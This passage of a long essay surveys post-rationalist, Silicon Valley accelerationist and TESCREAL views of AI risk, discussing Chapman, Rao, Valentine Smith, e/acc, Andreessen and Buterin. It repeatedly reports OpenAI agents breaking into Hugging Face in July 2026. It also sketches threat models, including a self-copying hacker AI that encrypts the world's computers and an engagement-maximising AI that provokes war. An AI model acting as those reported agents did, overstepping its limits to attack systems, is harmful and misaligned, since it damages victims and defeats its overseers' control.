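The post-rationalists all lost faith in the rationalists' method, but they disagree about AI. David Chapman thinks people should shut it down unless they can find a safe path. Venkatesh Rao equates fear of AI in particular with fear of ghosts. Michael Valentine Smith, the former CFAR instructor, accepts that the danger may be real but thinks people who are terrified of it are mostly suffering from something else.

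### Disaster without a superintelligence

In his 2023 web book *Better without AI*, Chapman starts with the AI systems companies already use, which make important social and cultural decisions that nobody understands. He fears that people will lose their ability to make sense of the world and so to act in it. Governments would take drastic steps that their leaders could not explain, and companies would follow strategies that their managers did not understand. The public might become helpless, or might revolt against the machines and wreck systems that keep people alive.

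Chapman places these disasters between the concerns of two fields. AI ethics mostly studies how states and companies use present systems to treat individuals unfairly, while AI safety studies how future systems might kill everyone. He thinks that dismissing either field is a mistake, but that both have neglected AI disasters that would kill many millions of people without wiping out humanity.

In one of Chapman's scenarios, companies build AI to hold people's attention, and it learns that political conflict does this well. It produces whatever stirs people up, and they organise against one another until a world war breaks out. The AI doesn't have to be smarter than a person or have any goal beyond increasing engagement. Chapman made parts of the story absurd on purpose, and one LessWrong reader who found it ridiculous ended up taking it much more seriously.

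Chapman attacks the premise that an AI could improve itself very fast. He describes a machine that redesigns itself in an instant, solves physics in seconds and kills everyone with nanotechnology. He agrees that nobody could stop such a machine, but he thinks the story depends on too many leaps. Rationalists usually reply that nanotechnology is only an example and that a superintelligence would find some other weapon. A LessWrong reviewer of the book knew this reply but wasn't sure it worked. The best substitute the reviewer had heard of was an engineered virus, which might cause enormous suffering without killing everyone. The reviewer also thought Chapman dismissed theoretical work on alignment too quickly.

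Chapman's objection leaves the premise in doubt, but it does little to weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the argument, which largely doesn't depend on that premise. Chapman also says we don't know how AI systems work or what they can do, and someone who believes that can't be very confident that the worst outcome is unlikely.

Arnold and Chapman (2024), in *Artificial Neurons Considered Harmful, Part 2*, an audio version of one chapter, call neural networks expensive, poorly understood, deceptive, "unfixably unreliable" and inherently limited. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits most of that description, but not the claim that the networks are inherently limited. An unreliable AI can still break into a company, and an AI that can do that is not limited in any reassuring sense.

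Chapman proposes seven practical actions and wants ordinary people to join in. The LessWrong reviewer liked these proposals best. They include tighter rules on collecting data and treating AI-generated content as a consumer hazard, with legal and social penalties like those for carcinogens. This work needs campaigners and lawyers more than mathematicians, and consumer protection campaigns have succeeded before.

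Chapman, a post-rationalist, counts a few dozen reasonably plausible stories in which AI turns out badly and none in which it turns out well. He would therefore shut it down, which puts him close to Yudkowsky on policy. In a reversal of the two groups' usual roles, a LessWrong commenter objected that good outcomes are possible too and that predictions of catastrophe have a poor record.

### Ghosts, salamanders and a bus timetable

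In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, an essay from the time of GPT-3, Rao accepts that a trading program could lose billions and that a bad software update could cause a pile-up of self-driving cars. He thinks engineers can manage such risks in the usual ways, as they do with bridges. He objects to the idea that AI is dangerous in a way that other machines are not.

He thinks this idea comes from "hyperanthropomorphism", which means attributing to machines "super" versions of human traits that we barely understand, such as intelligence or intention. He compares it to sailing with an old map marked "here be dragons" and packing spells against dragons when the real dangers are storms and sharks.

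Rao argues that a rising number doesn't necessarily show that general intelligence is rising, or even that general intelligence is one thing. His example is the number of moves a program looks ahead in the game of Go. People see a program look many moves ahead and conclude that a machine that looked further would be more intelligent in general. Rao jokes that a printed bus timetable arguably thinks 1,000 moves ahead, so by that standard it is smarter than any passenger who can't memorise it.

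Much of the essay is about consciousness. Rao borrows the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that there is something it is like to be a bat, and argues that "superintelligence" makes no sense unless there is something it is like to be the machine. He doesn't rule this out for computers. He imagines engineers replacing a salamander's brain cells one at a time with circuits that do the same job, and can't find a good reason why the salamander's experience would have to disappear.

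Rao rules out GPT-3 acquiring a self. A baby's confused sensations come from a real world, where near things differ from far ones and the baby's own body has an edge, so the baby can eventually tell itself apart from everything else. Rao calls the text and images of the internet a "junk-heap" of recordings, and he thinks a model trained on them has no world to discover and so never acquires a self. An AI that learned through a robot body might acquire one, but he thinks the chance of its becoming a special threat is about the same as the chance of discovering that ghosts are real.

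In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, Rao attacks the rationalists' first premise, that intelligence is a general ability to steer outcomes and that a machine could have more of it than we do. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, one reader reported giving up partway through because consciousness has so little to do with the community's fears. This is a serious problem for Rao, since a machine could be intelligent in Yudkowsky's sense without feeling anything. Another commenter asked why a machine could beat every human at chess but not at politics or war. A third pointed out that if the council diverts the road on Monday, the timetable will be wrong and will have no way to adjust.

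Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made the most damaging reply to Rao. Even if a powerful AI needs a body, he wrote, people can give it one, and sooner or later they will. He asked whether Rao thought that nobody would ever build such an AI, that it wouldn't want to crush humanity, or that it wouldn't be able to.

Rao's answer in the comments on his own site was better than the essay. He said that 100 times as much computing power would not make a machine 100 times as effective, because the world is hard to act on however fast you think. He suspected that the benefits of greater intelligence level off and that humans are already close to that point, which might be why evolution hasn't produced anything cleverer. This argument doesn't depend on consciousness, and it resembles Hanson's doubts about a sudden explosion. The evidence from evolution is weak, though, because a human brain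 has to run on food and fit through a birth canal, limits that don't apply to a data centre.

Another commenter told Rao that an AI would not have to be smarter than a person to do terrible damage. At the least, the commenter said, a program with the skills of a good hacker could copy itself, cooperate perfectly with its copies and encrypt the hard disks of most of the world's computers. Rao replied that this was well within the history of engineering risks, like a reactor meltdown. The commenter answered that humanity survives a meltdown and can do things differently next time. Rao thought further debate was futile and was happy to let history decide, but the commenter objected that nobody would be left to say so if the pessimists were right.

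Language models have since become agents that act on the world through computers, without needing robot bodies. Rao could reply that AI companies no longer rely only on text from the internet, and also train models by trial and error on tasks. He had allowed that there might be something it is like to be AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, because its training had more structure than a heap of text. But this defence would mean that the companies have started down the path he said could lead to a real alignment problem, and he could hardly go on rating that problem as no more likely than ghosts. His essay has not refuted the premise that machines can be generally capable, though how much power extra intelligence brings is still an open question.

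### The apocalypse game

Smith published "Here's the exit" on LessWrong in November 2022, the month FTX collapsed. Yudkowsky had told readers earlier that year to expect to lose. Smith wrote the post for people who were miserable about AI and did not know how to stop. He had been one of them in 2015 and 2016, when even how CFAR dealt with the rubbish at its workshops seemed to affect whether humanity would survive. He found this thrilling, except when he fell into despair, and it ended in severe depression and a brush with suicide.

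Smith argues that a racing heart prepares a person to fight or run in the next few minutes, but nothing anyone does in that time will settle what happens with AI. Anyone whose heart races at the thought of it is therefore reacting to something else. He thinks this is usually an older pain that has nothing to do with AI, and that thinking hard about the end of the world keeps the pain out of mind, as drink does for an alcoholic. The thinking becomes difficult to give up for the same reason. He advises readers to "land on Earth and get sober" by pausing for a few seconds when the frightening thoughts come, noticing their breathing and their feet, and gradually learning to feel the fear underneath.

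Smith is not disputing any premise of the catastrophe argument here, and he says the rationalists' reasoning about competition and machine goals may be perfectly correct. He disagrees with them about who is fit to act on it. He thinks people who work on AI while in this state make things worse, and that there is "basically no point" in their doing so until they have dissolved the pattern or can at least stop it from steering them.

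Many readers recognised themselves. One wrote that the advice would have been tremendously good for them in the past, but that they still thought AI might kill everyone. Other readers did not. One had never felt that kind of terror and still believed that AI would probably wipe out humanity. Another worried about being too calm and had tried picturing the disaster to test whether their belief was sincere, but felt a quiet sadness rather than panic. Since people can hold the belief without the terror, the terror can't be the whole explanation for it.

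Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, agreed that fear leads to bad decisions, but he disliked the choice between staying drunk and getting sober. He expected that people who were still working through their own problems had done almost all the important work in history. Another reader pointed out that working on one's traumas can take over a person's life as completely as AI can. Smith replied that he was not asking anyone to heal completely first, only to deal with this one pattern. That demand is more reasonable, but it still asks people to postpone the work until they have dealt with the pattern, and only they can judge when they have.

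One commenter tested the rule about minutes with a puzzle. You are locked in a room and will die of thirst in a few days. The door has a five-digit code, and trying all 100,000 possibilities at one a second would take nearly 28 hours. Nothing depends on the next few minutes, but you should obviously start typing. A second commenter replied that a pounding heart wouldn't help you type. Both were right, because a problem can be urgent without being a good reason to panic, a distinction that Smith's post tends to blur.

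Smith thinks the pain comes first and then becomes attached to AI. In the account of Anna Salamon, a co-founder of CFAR, the belief in AI risk comes first and the distress follows. Over 12 years she had talked to hundreds of people as they came to take the subject seriously, and she thought the change was often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion. People who used to buy a cup of cocoa without thinking began to wonder whether the money should go towards saving the world. Both probably happen, and a person looking back would find it hard to say which had happened to them.

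### What a fear can tell us

A commenter on Smith's post knew two people who were in despair about the environment. The commenter thought they had ordinary anxiety and had found a respectable reason for it, which kept them from seeing a doctor, but also noted that the environment is a real problem. Someone can fear a real danger for bad reasons, and finding the cause of the fear doesn't remove the danger.

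The source of someone's fear does change how much it should count as evidence. Suppose you think there is a 1 per cent chance that AI will escape human control, and a friend tells you she is terrified of it. If she would be terrified only after seeing something alarming, you should raise your estimate. If she has been unhappy for years and would be just as terrified whether or not the danger was real, your estimate should stay at 1 per cent. You still have to judge any argument she gives you on its merits.

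The same test applies to calm people. An engineer may be relaxed about AI because she has studied it, or because her salary depends on it and worrying is unpleasant. Rao writes that he can't begin to understand or empathise with people who are specially afraid of AI. This describes his own reaction, which is no better as evidence about AI than another person's panic.

Smith's theory is also very hard to test. He tells readers that if they need to know what to do about the real AI problem, that need comes from the addiction. This makes an objection another symptom, much as users of Kegan's stages could treat disagreement as immaturity. One reader proposed a fairer test, giving the same research problem to a frightened group and a calm one and seeing which made more progress. This could show whether fear helps people think, but not whether the fear is justified.

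Events can also frighten someone whom arguments had left fairly calm. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a 2026 post, is by a longtime reader of LessWrong. In 2022 an essay by Yudkowsky on the many ways AI could prove lethal had frightened the writer and seemed convincing, but the danger never felt very real until the attack on Hugging Face. Smith could say that the news merely stirred up an older pain, but he could say the same about any news, including news of a real catastrophe.

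### Where the scene went

The New Atlantis reports that one person familiar with the post-rationalists identified their defining maxim as Sarah Perry's line that it is better to be interesting and wrong than right and boring. A scene that admires this attitude is unlikely to settle on one view of AI, and people in and around TPOT came to hold several.

Some post-rationalists began to watch language models closely. The pseudonymous writer janus, who was near the scene but not central to it, argued in the 2022 essay "Simulators" that a model trained to predict text is better understood as something that can play many characters than as a single agent with its own goals. Janus went on to hold long conversations with models and publish what the models did. Rao took a more practical interest. He wrote his essay on AI fears for a series he called "Mediocre Computing", and Flux later interviewed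 him about how language models work and how to live with them. A person can take either kind of interest without settling on a p(doom).

Others were drawn to accelerationism. The e/acc movement formed in 2022 among pseudonymous Twitter accounts that shared some of TPOT's audience and its taste for jokes that might be serious. Gordon Worley went into AI safety instead, and founded a small institute that applied phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience, to alignment. Some people combined post-rationalist habits with safety work. One of Smith's commenters limited their work on existential risk to what they could sustain, kept other clients, and practised trauma processing and attention to the body. These examples don't show how many people took each route.

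It is not clear that the behaviour of AI agents in 2026 changed the minds of Chapman, Rao, Smith or Worley. Chapman had the least to revise, since he had already said that companies were deploying systems they did not understand. Rao has since published an essay called "Cognitive Mercantilism", and its subtitle, "AI panic weirdly resembles the anxiety that accompanied early capitalism", suggests that he has not retracted his views. Smith came closest to reconsidering in the comments on his own post, where he told one of his harshest critics that he had been taking in the criticism, though he strongly disputed its account of his motives. Worley's *A Short History of Postrationality*, an essay he had Anthropic's model Claude produce from a transcript, is mostly about people, books and Zen.

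## Silicon Valley's technological optimism and the accelerationists

Most technology workers have never belonged to the rationalists or the post-rationalists. They took their ideas about the future from the wider culture of Silicon Valley, where people had high hopes for computers long before many there came to fear AI. Those who want to stop AI and those who want to speed it up both came from that culture and still share many of its habits.

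### From the communes to *Wired*

In 1964 student protesters in Berkeley wore punched computer cards around their necks, because they saw the computer as a symbol of the army, the corporation and a university that processed people like data. By the 1990s many people of the same generation thought computers would set everyone free. Fred Turner, a media historian at Stanford, explains the change in his 2006 book *From Counterculture to Cyberculture*, largely through the career of Stewart Brand.

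Turner distinguishes the students who marched to change the government from those who gave up on politics and moved to communes. The second group hoped to change society by changing their own minds, and they needed good tools to live outside it. Brand's *Whole Earth Catalog*, launched in 1968, reviewed such tools. That year he also helped film Douglas Engelbart's public demonstration of the computer mouse. Most of the communes soon failed, but Brand and his friends moved on to computers. He co-founded an early online community, the WELL, in 1985, and Kevin Kelly, who had worked for him as an editor, helped run *Wired* magazine from its launch in 1993. They brought with them the belief that small groups with the right tools could do more for freedom than governments could.

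The British academics Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron gave this outlook its best-known name in *The Californian Ideology*, published in *Mute* in 1995. The version they sent to the Nettime mailing list describes a new faith that combines "the free-wheeling spirit of the hippies and the entrepreneurial zeal of the yuppies". Its believers expected information technology to free everyone, and they wanted the government not to interfere. Barbrook and Cameron objected that the entrepreneurs owed a great deal to the state, because public money had paid for the early internet and much of the computer industry.

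Louis Rossetto, the co-founder of *Wired*, replied that the essay showed a profound ignorance of economics. Kelly was less hostile, writing in *The California Ideology* that he first thought the ideology was imaginary but had become more sympathetic to the idea that it exists.

The essay was a polemic, and Barbrook told Schneider (2023), in *Polemic Becomes Canon*, that Marx and Engels's *The German Ideology* inspired it. Hepp, Schmitz and Schneider (2023) argue that the ideology came from hackers, early online communities and researchers who valued merit, as well as from companies trying to protect their market position. Many of the people who were optimistic about technology had nothing to sell, although the essay is easy to read as saying that such optimism is just a sales pitch. Their hopes did later prove useful to people who had something to sell.

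### Noah Smith's four eras

The economics blogger Noah Smith, writing on his site Noahpinion, divides San Francisco's technology culture since the turn of the century into a Rebel Era (2001–2012), a Corporate Era (2012–2019), an Interregnum (2020–2022) and the AI Era that followed.

In the Rebel Era the money was mostly on the Peninsula, the suburbs south of San Francisco where Google and Apple had their offices. People who started companies in the city tended to want a more bohemian life. They went to Burning Man and warehouse parties, and wrote code together at Noisebridge, a shared workshop. Smith says they believed that social hierarchies depended on controlling information, so breaking that control would topple them.

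He says the organisation that mattered most to them was the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for freedom of information on the internet, and that it was more important in those years than rationalism or LessWrong. That is very likely true but unsurprising, since LessWrong did not open until 2009 and the rationalists gathered across the bay in Berkeley. It is also weak evidence about the people who went on to found AI companies, some of whom were in London. The claim is more useful for understanding the deep suspicion a young engineer in the city would have absorbed in 2005 towards anyone who wanted to control what people could do with a computer.

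The Peninsula seems to have been less conventional than the starched shirts and cubicles Smith describes. Smith calls himself a "quasi-outsider" and has never worked in the industry. One of his readers, who joined a company on the Peninsula soon after it went public, remembered a story that its head of engineering had threatened to take a baseball bat to the windscreen of any excessively fancy car he saw in the car park after the share sale. In the same discussion on Noahpinion, a commenter warned that claims about the culture of technology firms in the 2000s should be treated with care.

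Smith wrote in an earlier Noahpinion post that investors suddenly put their money into cryptocurrency during the Interregnum. That boom made Sam Bankman-Fried rich enough to fund AI safety work. When the excitement moved to AI, engineers, young founders and junior investors came to the parties, and so did some amateur philosophers, many of them effective altruists. By then people could pick up strong opinions about the end of the world without reading any of the arguments.

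### Habits that both camps share

People in computing learn to expect exponential growth. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, which amounts to a millionfold increase over forty years. An engineer who lived through it has good reason to distrust anyone who says a machine will never do something. Ray Kurzweil turned the pattern into a Law of Accelerating Returns, by which technical advances speed up further advances, and the young Yudkowsky reasoned in much the same way. But rapid progress can stall. Airliners became much faster until the 1960s and have hardly gained speed since.

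They also have great faith in small teams. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for a billion dollars in 2012. People who saw that happen can easily believe that a few programmers could build a superintelligence, or that a few researchers in Berkeley could make one safe.

Silicon Valley's respect for contrarians has a financial basis. Suppose an investor puts $1 million into each of twenty start-ups. If nineteen fail and one returns $50 million, the investor gets back two and a half times the total investment. Investors can therefore profit by listening to strange people who are probably wrong and treating expert consensus as an opportunity. Both the rationalists and the accelerationists benefited from this openness. But the strategy works because investors can't lose more than they put in, and nobody can limit the losses from an AI catastrophe in that way.

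The two camps disagree about government. Yudkowsky, who once planned to evade regulators, now wants governments to monitor computer chips. To an engineer who grew up with the EFF's campaigns, such monitoring can sound like what the internet was supposed to prevent, regardless of the technical argument for it.

### "Better us than them"

In *The Californian Ideology Revisited*, Uluorta and Quill (2022) find that the Californian Ideology is rooted in technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and that people can only adapt to it. A person who believes this about AI can decide to build it despite being terrified of it.

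In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In May he emailed Musk that people could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made the email public. He and Musk announced OpenAI that December. Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that Altman was still issuing loud warnings about AI eleven years later. By then his company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

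Other heads of AI companies have voiced fears like Altman's. Musk has put the chance that AI destroys humanity as high as 20 per cent, and Dario Amodei gives a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". Ghaffary, in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, notes that people have often dismissed such predictions as marketing, or as a way for executives to present themselves as the technology's best stewards. Altman wrote his email privately, before there was anything to market, which is some evidence that he was sincere. But he was writing to a rich man who already feared AI, so the evidence isn't perfect.

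People can sincerely believe this reasoning and still be wrong. Suppose your rivals would build AI with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, you would build it with a 10 per cent chance, and you have a one in three chance of getting there first. If you join the race, the overall risk falls from 20 per cent to ⅓ × 10 + ⅔ × 20, or about 17 per cent. But suppose your entry also makes everybody hurry, which adds 5 points to each company's risk, including yours. The total is then ⅓ × 15 + ⅔ × 25, or about 22 per cent, which is higher than the 20 per cent risk if you had stayed out.

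Nobody knows the real numbers, and founders have strong reasons to guess in their own favor. Each company can believe it is more careful than the others, but that can't be true of all of them.

The technology also may not arrive on schedule. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, but as far as anyone knows they have never cloned a person, because laws and public disgust stopped them. AI is much harder to stop, since it could bring far more money and military power. Still, whether AI is inevitable depends partly on how many talented people believe in it and act accordingly.

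### The physics of e/acc

The accelerationists don't need this excuse, because they think building AI fast is good. Guillaume Verdon, the founder of a company called Extropic, announced "effective accelerationism" (e/acc) under his Twitter pseudonym, Beff Jezos, in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* records that several people replied by asking what on earth e/acc was.

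The name "effective accelerationism" began partly as a joke at the expense of effective altruism (EA). In a conversation with the investor Marc Andreessen, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Jezos says that EA was popular and "we decided to troll them a bit". Another founder, bayeslord, says they had bonded over the belief that competition and capitalism drive progress, and that they did not want to hand control of these forces to "a few hall monitors".

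In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff bases the movement's theory on the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter arranges itself to absorb energy and give it off as heat. Beff concludes that the universe favours forms of matter that capture more energy, and that life, intelligence and capitalism are successively better ways of doing this. The movement therefore aims to follow the "will of the universe" by helping civilisation grow and use more energy.

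The physics doesn't support that much. One of the results behind it is that a process which releases heat q into surroundings at temperature T is e^(q/kT) times as likely as its exact reverse, where k is Boltzmann's constant. If q is ten times kT, the process is about 22,000 times as likely to run forwards as backwards. This helps explain why broken eggs don't reassemble. But the result only compares a process with its own reverse, so it can't be used to show that a civilisation that uses a lot of energy is more likely to exist than one that uses less.

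Even if the universe did favour such civilisations, that would not make them good. A reader of the notes asks Beff to imagine that his mother has cancer and her doctor refuses to treat it because it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the soil.

Beff has a better argument for competition, based on the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the more a population varies in fitness, the faster its average fitness rises. Suppose half the firms in an industry use a method that halves their size every year, and half use one that makes them grow by 50 per cent. At first the average growth factor is 1, meaning no growth. After a year, firms using the better method make up three-quarters of the industry, so the average growth factor rises to 1.25. If a regulator had made every firm use an average method, it would have stayed at 1. Beff therefore wants as much freedom to experiment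 as possible.

This is quite a good defence of markets, but the average rises because the bad method becomes less common while the firms that use the good one survive. If one firm's mistake could destroy all the others, more variety would mean more chances of losing everything, with no one left to learn from the mistake.

Beff also says that e/acc has no particular allegiance to biological life, and thinks intelligence will have to move into machines to spread to the stars. He claims that conscious machines would outcompete unconscious "zombie" ones, so there is no need to fear a universe without experience. Yudkowsky held a rather similar view in 2000. Many of e/acc's followers don't go nearly so far. They like technology and expect it to make human lives longer and better.

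### Andreessen's case against delay

Marc Andreessen helped create one of the first popular web browsers and later co-founded the investment firm a16z, which funds AI companies. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) makes a more conventional case. He argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Since populations are shrinking and resources are limited, he concludes that further growth has to come from technology. Citing the economist William Nordhaus, he says that the creators of a technology keep only about 2 per cent of the value it produces and the rest goes to everyone else.

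Andreessen puts Beff Jezos and bayeslord at the top of his list of "patron saints", which also includes Brand, Kelly, Rossetto and Kurzweil. His manifesto is more ambitious than he admits, as the title of Meyer (2023), *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, suggests. Andreessen says he is not a utopian, but he wants everyone to have a thousand times as much energy as people in rich countries use now, and a population of 50 billion or more.

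Like Yudkowsky, Andreessen believes that the world is "poised for an intelligence takeoff", but he is sure that "all the machines work for us". In an essay that June, he had argued that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it has no evolved drives. The rationalists reply that a program with a goal has reason to acquire resources even if it never evolved. Software does not have to be alive to do something its makers did not intend, as when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

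Andreessen's strongest argument is that slowing AI down will cause deaths. If AI could prevent car crashes, cure diseases or stop pandemics, some of the people who die during each year of delay would otherwise have lived. He calls such deaths "a form of murder".

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that a year's delay would result in 6 million more deaths. That is 0.075 per cent of the roughly 8 billion people alive. If the delay lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points, it would save more lives than it lost, on average. Even if AI would prevent all deaths, the threshold would be only 0.75 points. Andreessen lists existential risk among the names for a campaign of "demoralization", but his argument depends on counting lives, as effective altruists do, and that calculation can support either speed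 or delay.

He could answer that a delay might not reduce the risk at all. If only careful companies stop, people lose the cures and get no safety in return. This is his best reply, but it doesn't justify calling a pause murder, because it makes the value of a pause depend on who would join it and what they would do with the time.

Whether to hurry also depends on the size of the risk. In a 2024 interview on 80,000 Hours, the presenter, Rob Wiblin, said that people should hurry if the chance of AI going rogue is one in 10,000, but that hurrying is crazy if it is one in two. He thought the chance was around 10 per cent, which he called "almost a maximally inconvenient probability".

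### Who should hold the controls?

The accelerationists also worry that governments would use the fear of AI to take control of it. Andreessen relies on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy is spread among millions of people and that no central planner can gather it. Beff adds that a planner's model will always be much simpler than the society it describes, and that a system run from the top fails badly when the people at the top are corrupt.

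Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, takes this danger very seriously. He told 80,000 Hours that the Russian authorities let protesters march, use cameras and facial recognition to identify them, and knock on their doors at two in the morning days or weeks later. He suggests that anyone who favors a world authority over AI should imagine picking the government that runs it at random. Wiblin admitted that he trusted authority partly because he had grown up in Australia, whereas Buterin comes from Russia. Wiblin suspects that this difference in trust causes more of the disagreement about AI than any technical question does.

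Cautious people reply that someone has to be able to switch off a dangerous system, and that rival companies will find it hard to slow down without a common authority. They can also point out that private firms concentrate power. Only a handful of companies can afford to train the most capable models, although Andreessen writes that markets prevent monopolies.

The accelerationists would prefer many AIs in many hands, so that none could dominate. Buterin finds this attractive but fears it would be unstable, and arithmetic shows why. Suppose one AI is 10 per cent more capable than another and both double every year. The first will stay 10 per cent ahead. But suppose more capable systems also improve themselves at a faster rate, so that growth is proportional to the square of capability. A system that starts at x will then reach x/(1 − xt) after time t. Starting from 1.1 and 1, the two systems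 reach 110 and 10 when t is 0.9, so the first is then eleven times as capable as the second.

So the case for decentralisation depends on whether a single AI project can get far ahead of the others, which Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in 2008. If Hanson was right that none can, competition may keep them all in check, but if Yudkowsky was right that one can, competition only determines which one does.

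### Did past alarms fail?

Andreessen's remaining argument is that people have always feared technology and have usually been wrong. His best example is nuclear power. He calls the failure to build more of it perhaps the most catastrophic mistake in Western society in his lifetime, and the fact that coal smoke has killed far more people than reactors have gives him some support. His claim that the Precautionary Principle was invented to block nuclear power is less convincing. The principle is usually traced to West Germany's environmental policy of the early 1970s, which was also concerned with air pollution.

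Buterin accepts much of this. He says that the world wars and the Spanish flu are visible on a chart of life expectancy over the last century, but that the upward trend outweighs them. Germany was a better place to live in 1955 than in 1930.

But some alarms look false only because people acted on them. Scientists warned that certain gases were destroying the ozone layer, governments banned the gases, and the layer began to recover. One of Rao's critics also pointed out that if a prediction of extinction came true, nobody would be left to record that it had been correct.

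Buterin thinks the answer depends on which historical pattern AI follows. If it is like the printing press, people will complain and then benefit. But it might instead resemble the much rarer cases in which a more capable species displaced a weaker one, often brutally. AI has been a tool so far, but he thinks it is trending towards something that could be an alternative to humans. The failure of past alarms about tools is good evidence about other tools, but much weaker evidence about a machine that can act by itself. The agents of 2026 have made the comparison with species displacement harder to dismiss.

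### Buterin's middle position

Both Andreessen and a Twitter account devoted to preventing extinction by AI approvingly shared an essay that Buterin published in November 2023. The essay adapts a familiar internet cartoon of a boy at a fork in the road, with a bright castle one way and a dark one the other. Buterin adds a bear chasing the boy, so he has to run, but he can still take the wrong road.

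Buterin calls his position d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive, and also for decentralised, democratic or differential. He wants people to speed up technologies, such as vaccines and secure software, that protect people without giving anyone power over them. He would also speed up tools that let people work closely with AI, leading eventually to brain implants, so that people might merge with AI instead of being left behind by it. Unchained quotes his complaint that too many plans from both camps involve giving a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hoping for the best.

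In the 2024 interview he put the chance of a terrible outcome at 8 or 9 per cent, slightly down from the year before, because AI had improved more slowly than many people expected. AI has since improved quickly enough to remove that reason for optimism.

The main objection to d/acc is that its defences may come too late. Buterin admitted that his list of defences would help a great deal if superintelligence were fifty years away, but hardly at all if it were five. Attackers may also have a lasting advantage. It is probably easier to train an AI to manipulate people than to protect them from manipulation, because the attacker can easily measure success.

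Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, went further, writing that the world could not "just accelerate the good", according to Bitcoinist. He proposed legal liability for the harm that AI does and, if that proved too weak, a "soft pause" that would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. The pause would require special chips and an international body able to disable them. Buterin had wanted to avoid both catastrophe and central control, but his plan for short timelines relied on fairly central control. Anyone who takes both dangers seriously would probably have to accept the same compromise.

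### Where the leaders stood in autumn 2026

The best-known accelerationists had not publicly changed their position by the spring of 2026. On 1 January, a16z's podcast re-ran Horowitz and Andreessen (2023), in which the firm's two founders discuss the manifesto. In April the firm posted *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a debate between Buterin and Verdon. The summary in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* still describes e/acc as arguing for progress as fast as possible. All this happened before the attack on Hugging Face, so it is weak evidence of what Andreessen or Verdon thought in the autumn.

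Others were still optimistic in September. Ghaffary reports that executives at Nvidia and OpenAI were hailing the start of an "AGI era" as Coxon's warning spread. A discussion on Newcomer's *How Tech's San Francisco Values Gave Way to the Right* describes a group of right-wing technology executives who have been very dismissive of public worries about AI. They had an ally in Trump, who quickly rejected an international slowdown.

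OpenAI's leaders differed in tone. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that nobody was prepared for the consequences of a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence, and he called for companies to coordinate a slowdown if necessary. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit that week, saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

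Few of the people who had moved were former optimists. Altman and Amodei had been talking about the danger for years, and had mainly changed their minds about how to respond to it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Ghaffary that the world would benefit if the industry found a lawful, verifiable way to pace the release of powerful models together. If companies can do that, their founders lose much of their original reason for building AI, which was that it was coming anyway. But both Anthropic and OpenAI were about to sell shares to the public, and their new shareholders would probably want them to go faster.

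## Scholars who trace AI-risk fears to an older ideology

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres think accelerationists and the people who want to stop AI belong to the same movement, though the two groups regard each other as a menace. Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of language models, and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Torres spent ten years in the movement and worked on AI safety there. Their paper "The TESCREAL bundle" appeared in April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal First Monday. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they wanted to know how artificial general intelligence became a dominant goal in AI and what motivates people to build it.

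### Seven ideologies in one bundle

TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians want to bring about superhuman intelligence and make sure it turns out well. Yudkowsky called himself one in 2000. Modern cosmists, such as Ben Goertzel, hope people will merge with machines and spread through the universe.

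Gebru and Torres treat the seven ideologies as one bundle partly because they involve many of the same people. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both came from the Extropians, and Bostrom went on to co-found the World Transhumanist Association and to give longtermists the concept of existential risk. The ideologies also share a picture of the future in which superintelligence enables redesigned people or digital minds to live forever and fill the galaxy.

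In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) interviewed Torres and three other contributors to the special issue. Torres explained that, in this view, a superintelligence with the right values brings paradise and one with the wrong values kills everyone by default. The hope and the fear therefore depend on the same belief about what such a machine could do, which is the best reason for studying them together. At least one accelerationist accepted being grouped this way. Truthdig reports that Marc Andreessen's Twitter profile for a while described him as a "TESCREAList".

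Torres also uses the bundle to explain why the AI companies exist. Torres told Hendrix that the profit motive is enough to explain what oil companies do, but is perhaps less than half of the explanation for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In Torres's account, the founders of those companies took the idea of superintelligence from this movement, and without these ideologies "we almost certainly would not be talking about AGI right now".

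That claim goes too far, because researchers wanted general machine intelligence decades before there were any Extropians. The scientists who gave AI its name at Dartmouth College in 1956 hoped to simulate every feature of intelligence, and in 1965 the economist Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. The movement deserves more credit for making the goal respectable again after 2000, when most AI researchers had settled for narrower ones, and for finding some of the first funding.

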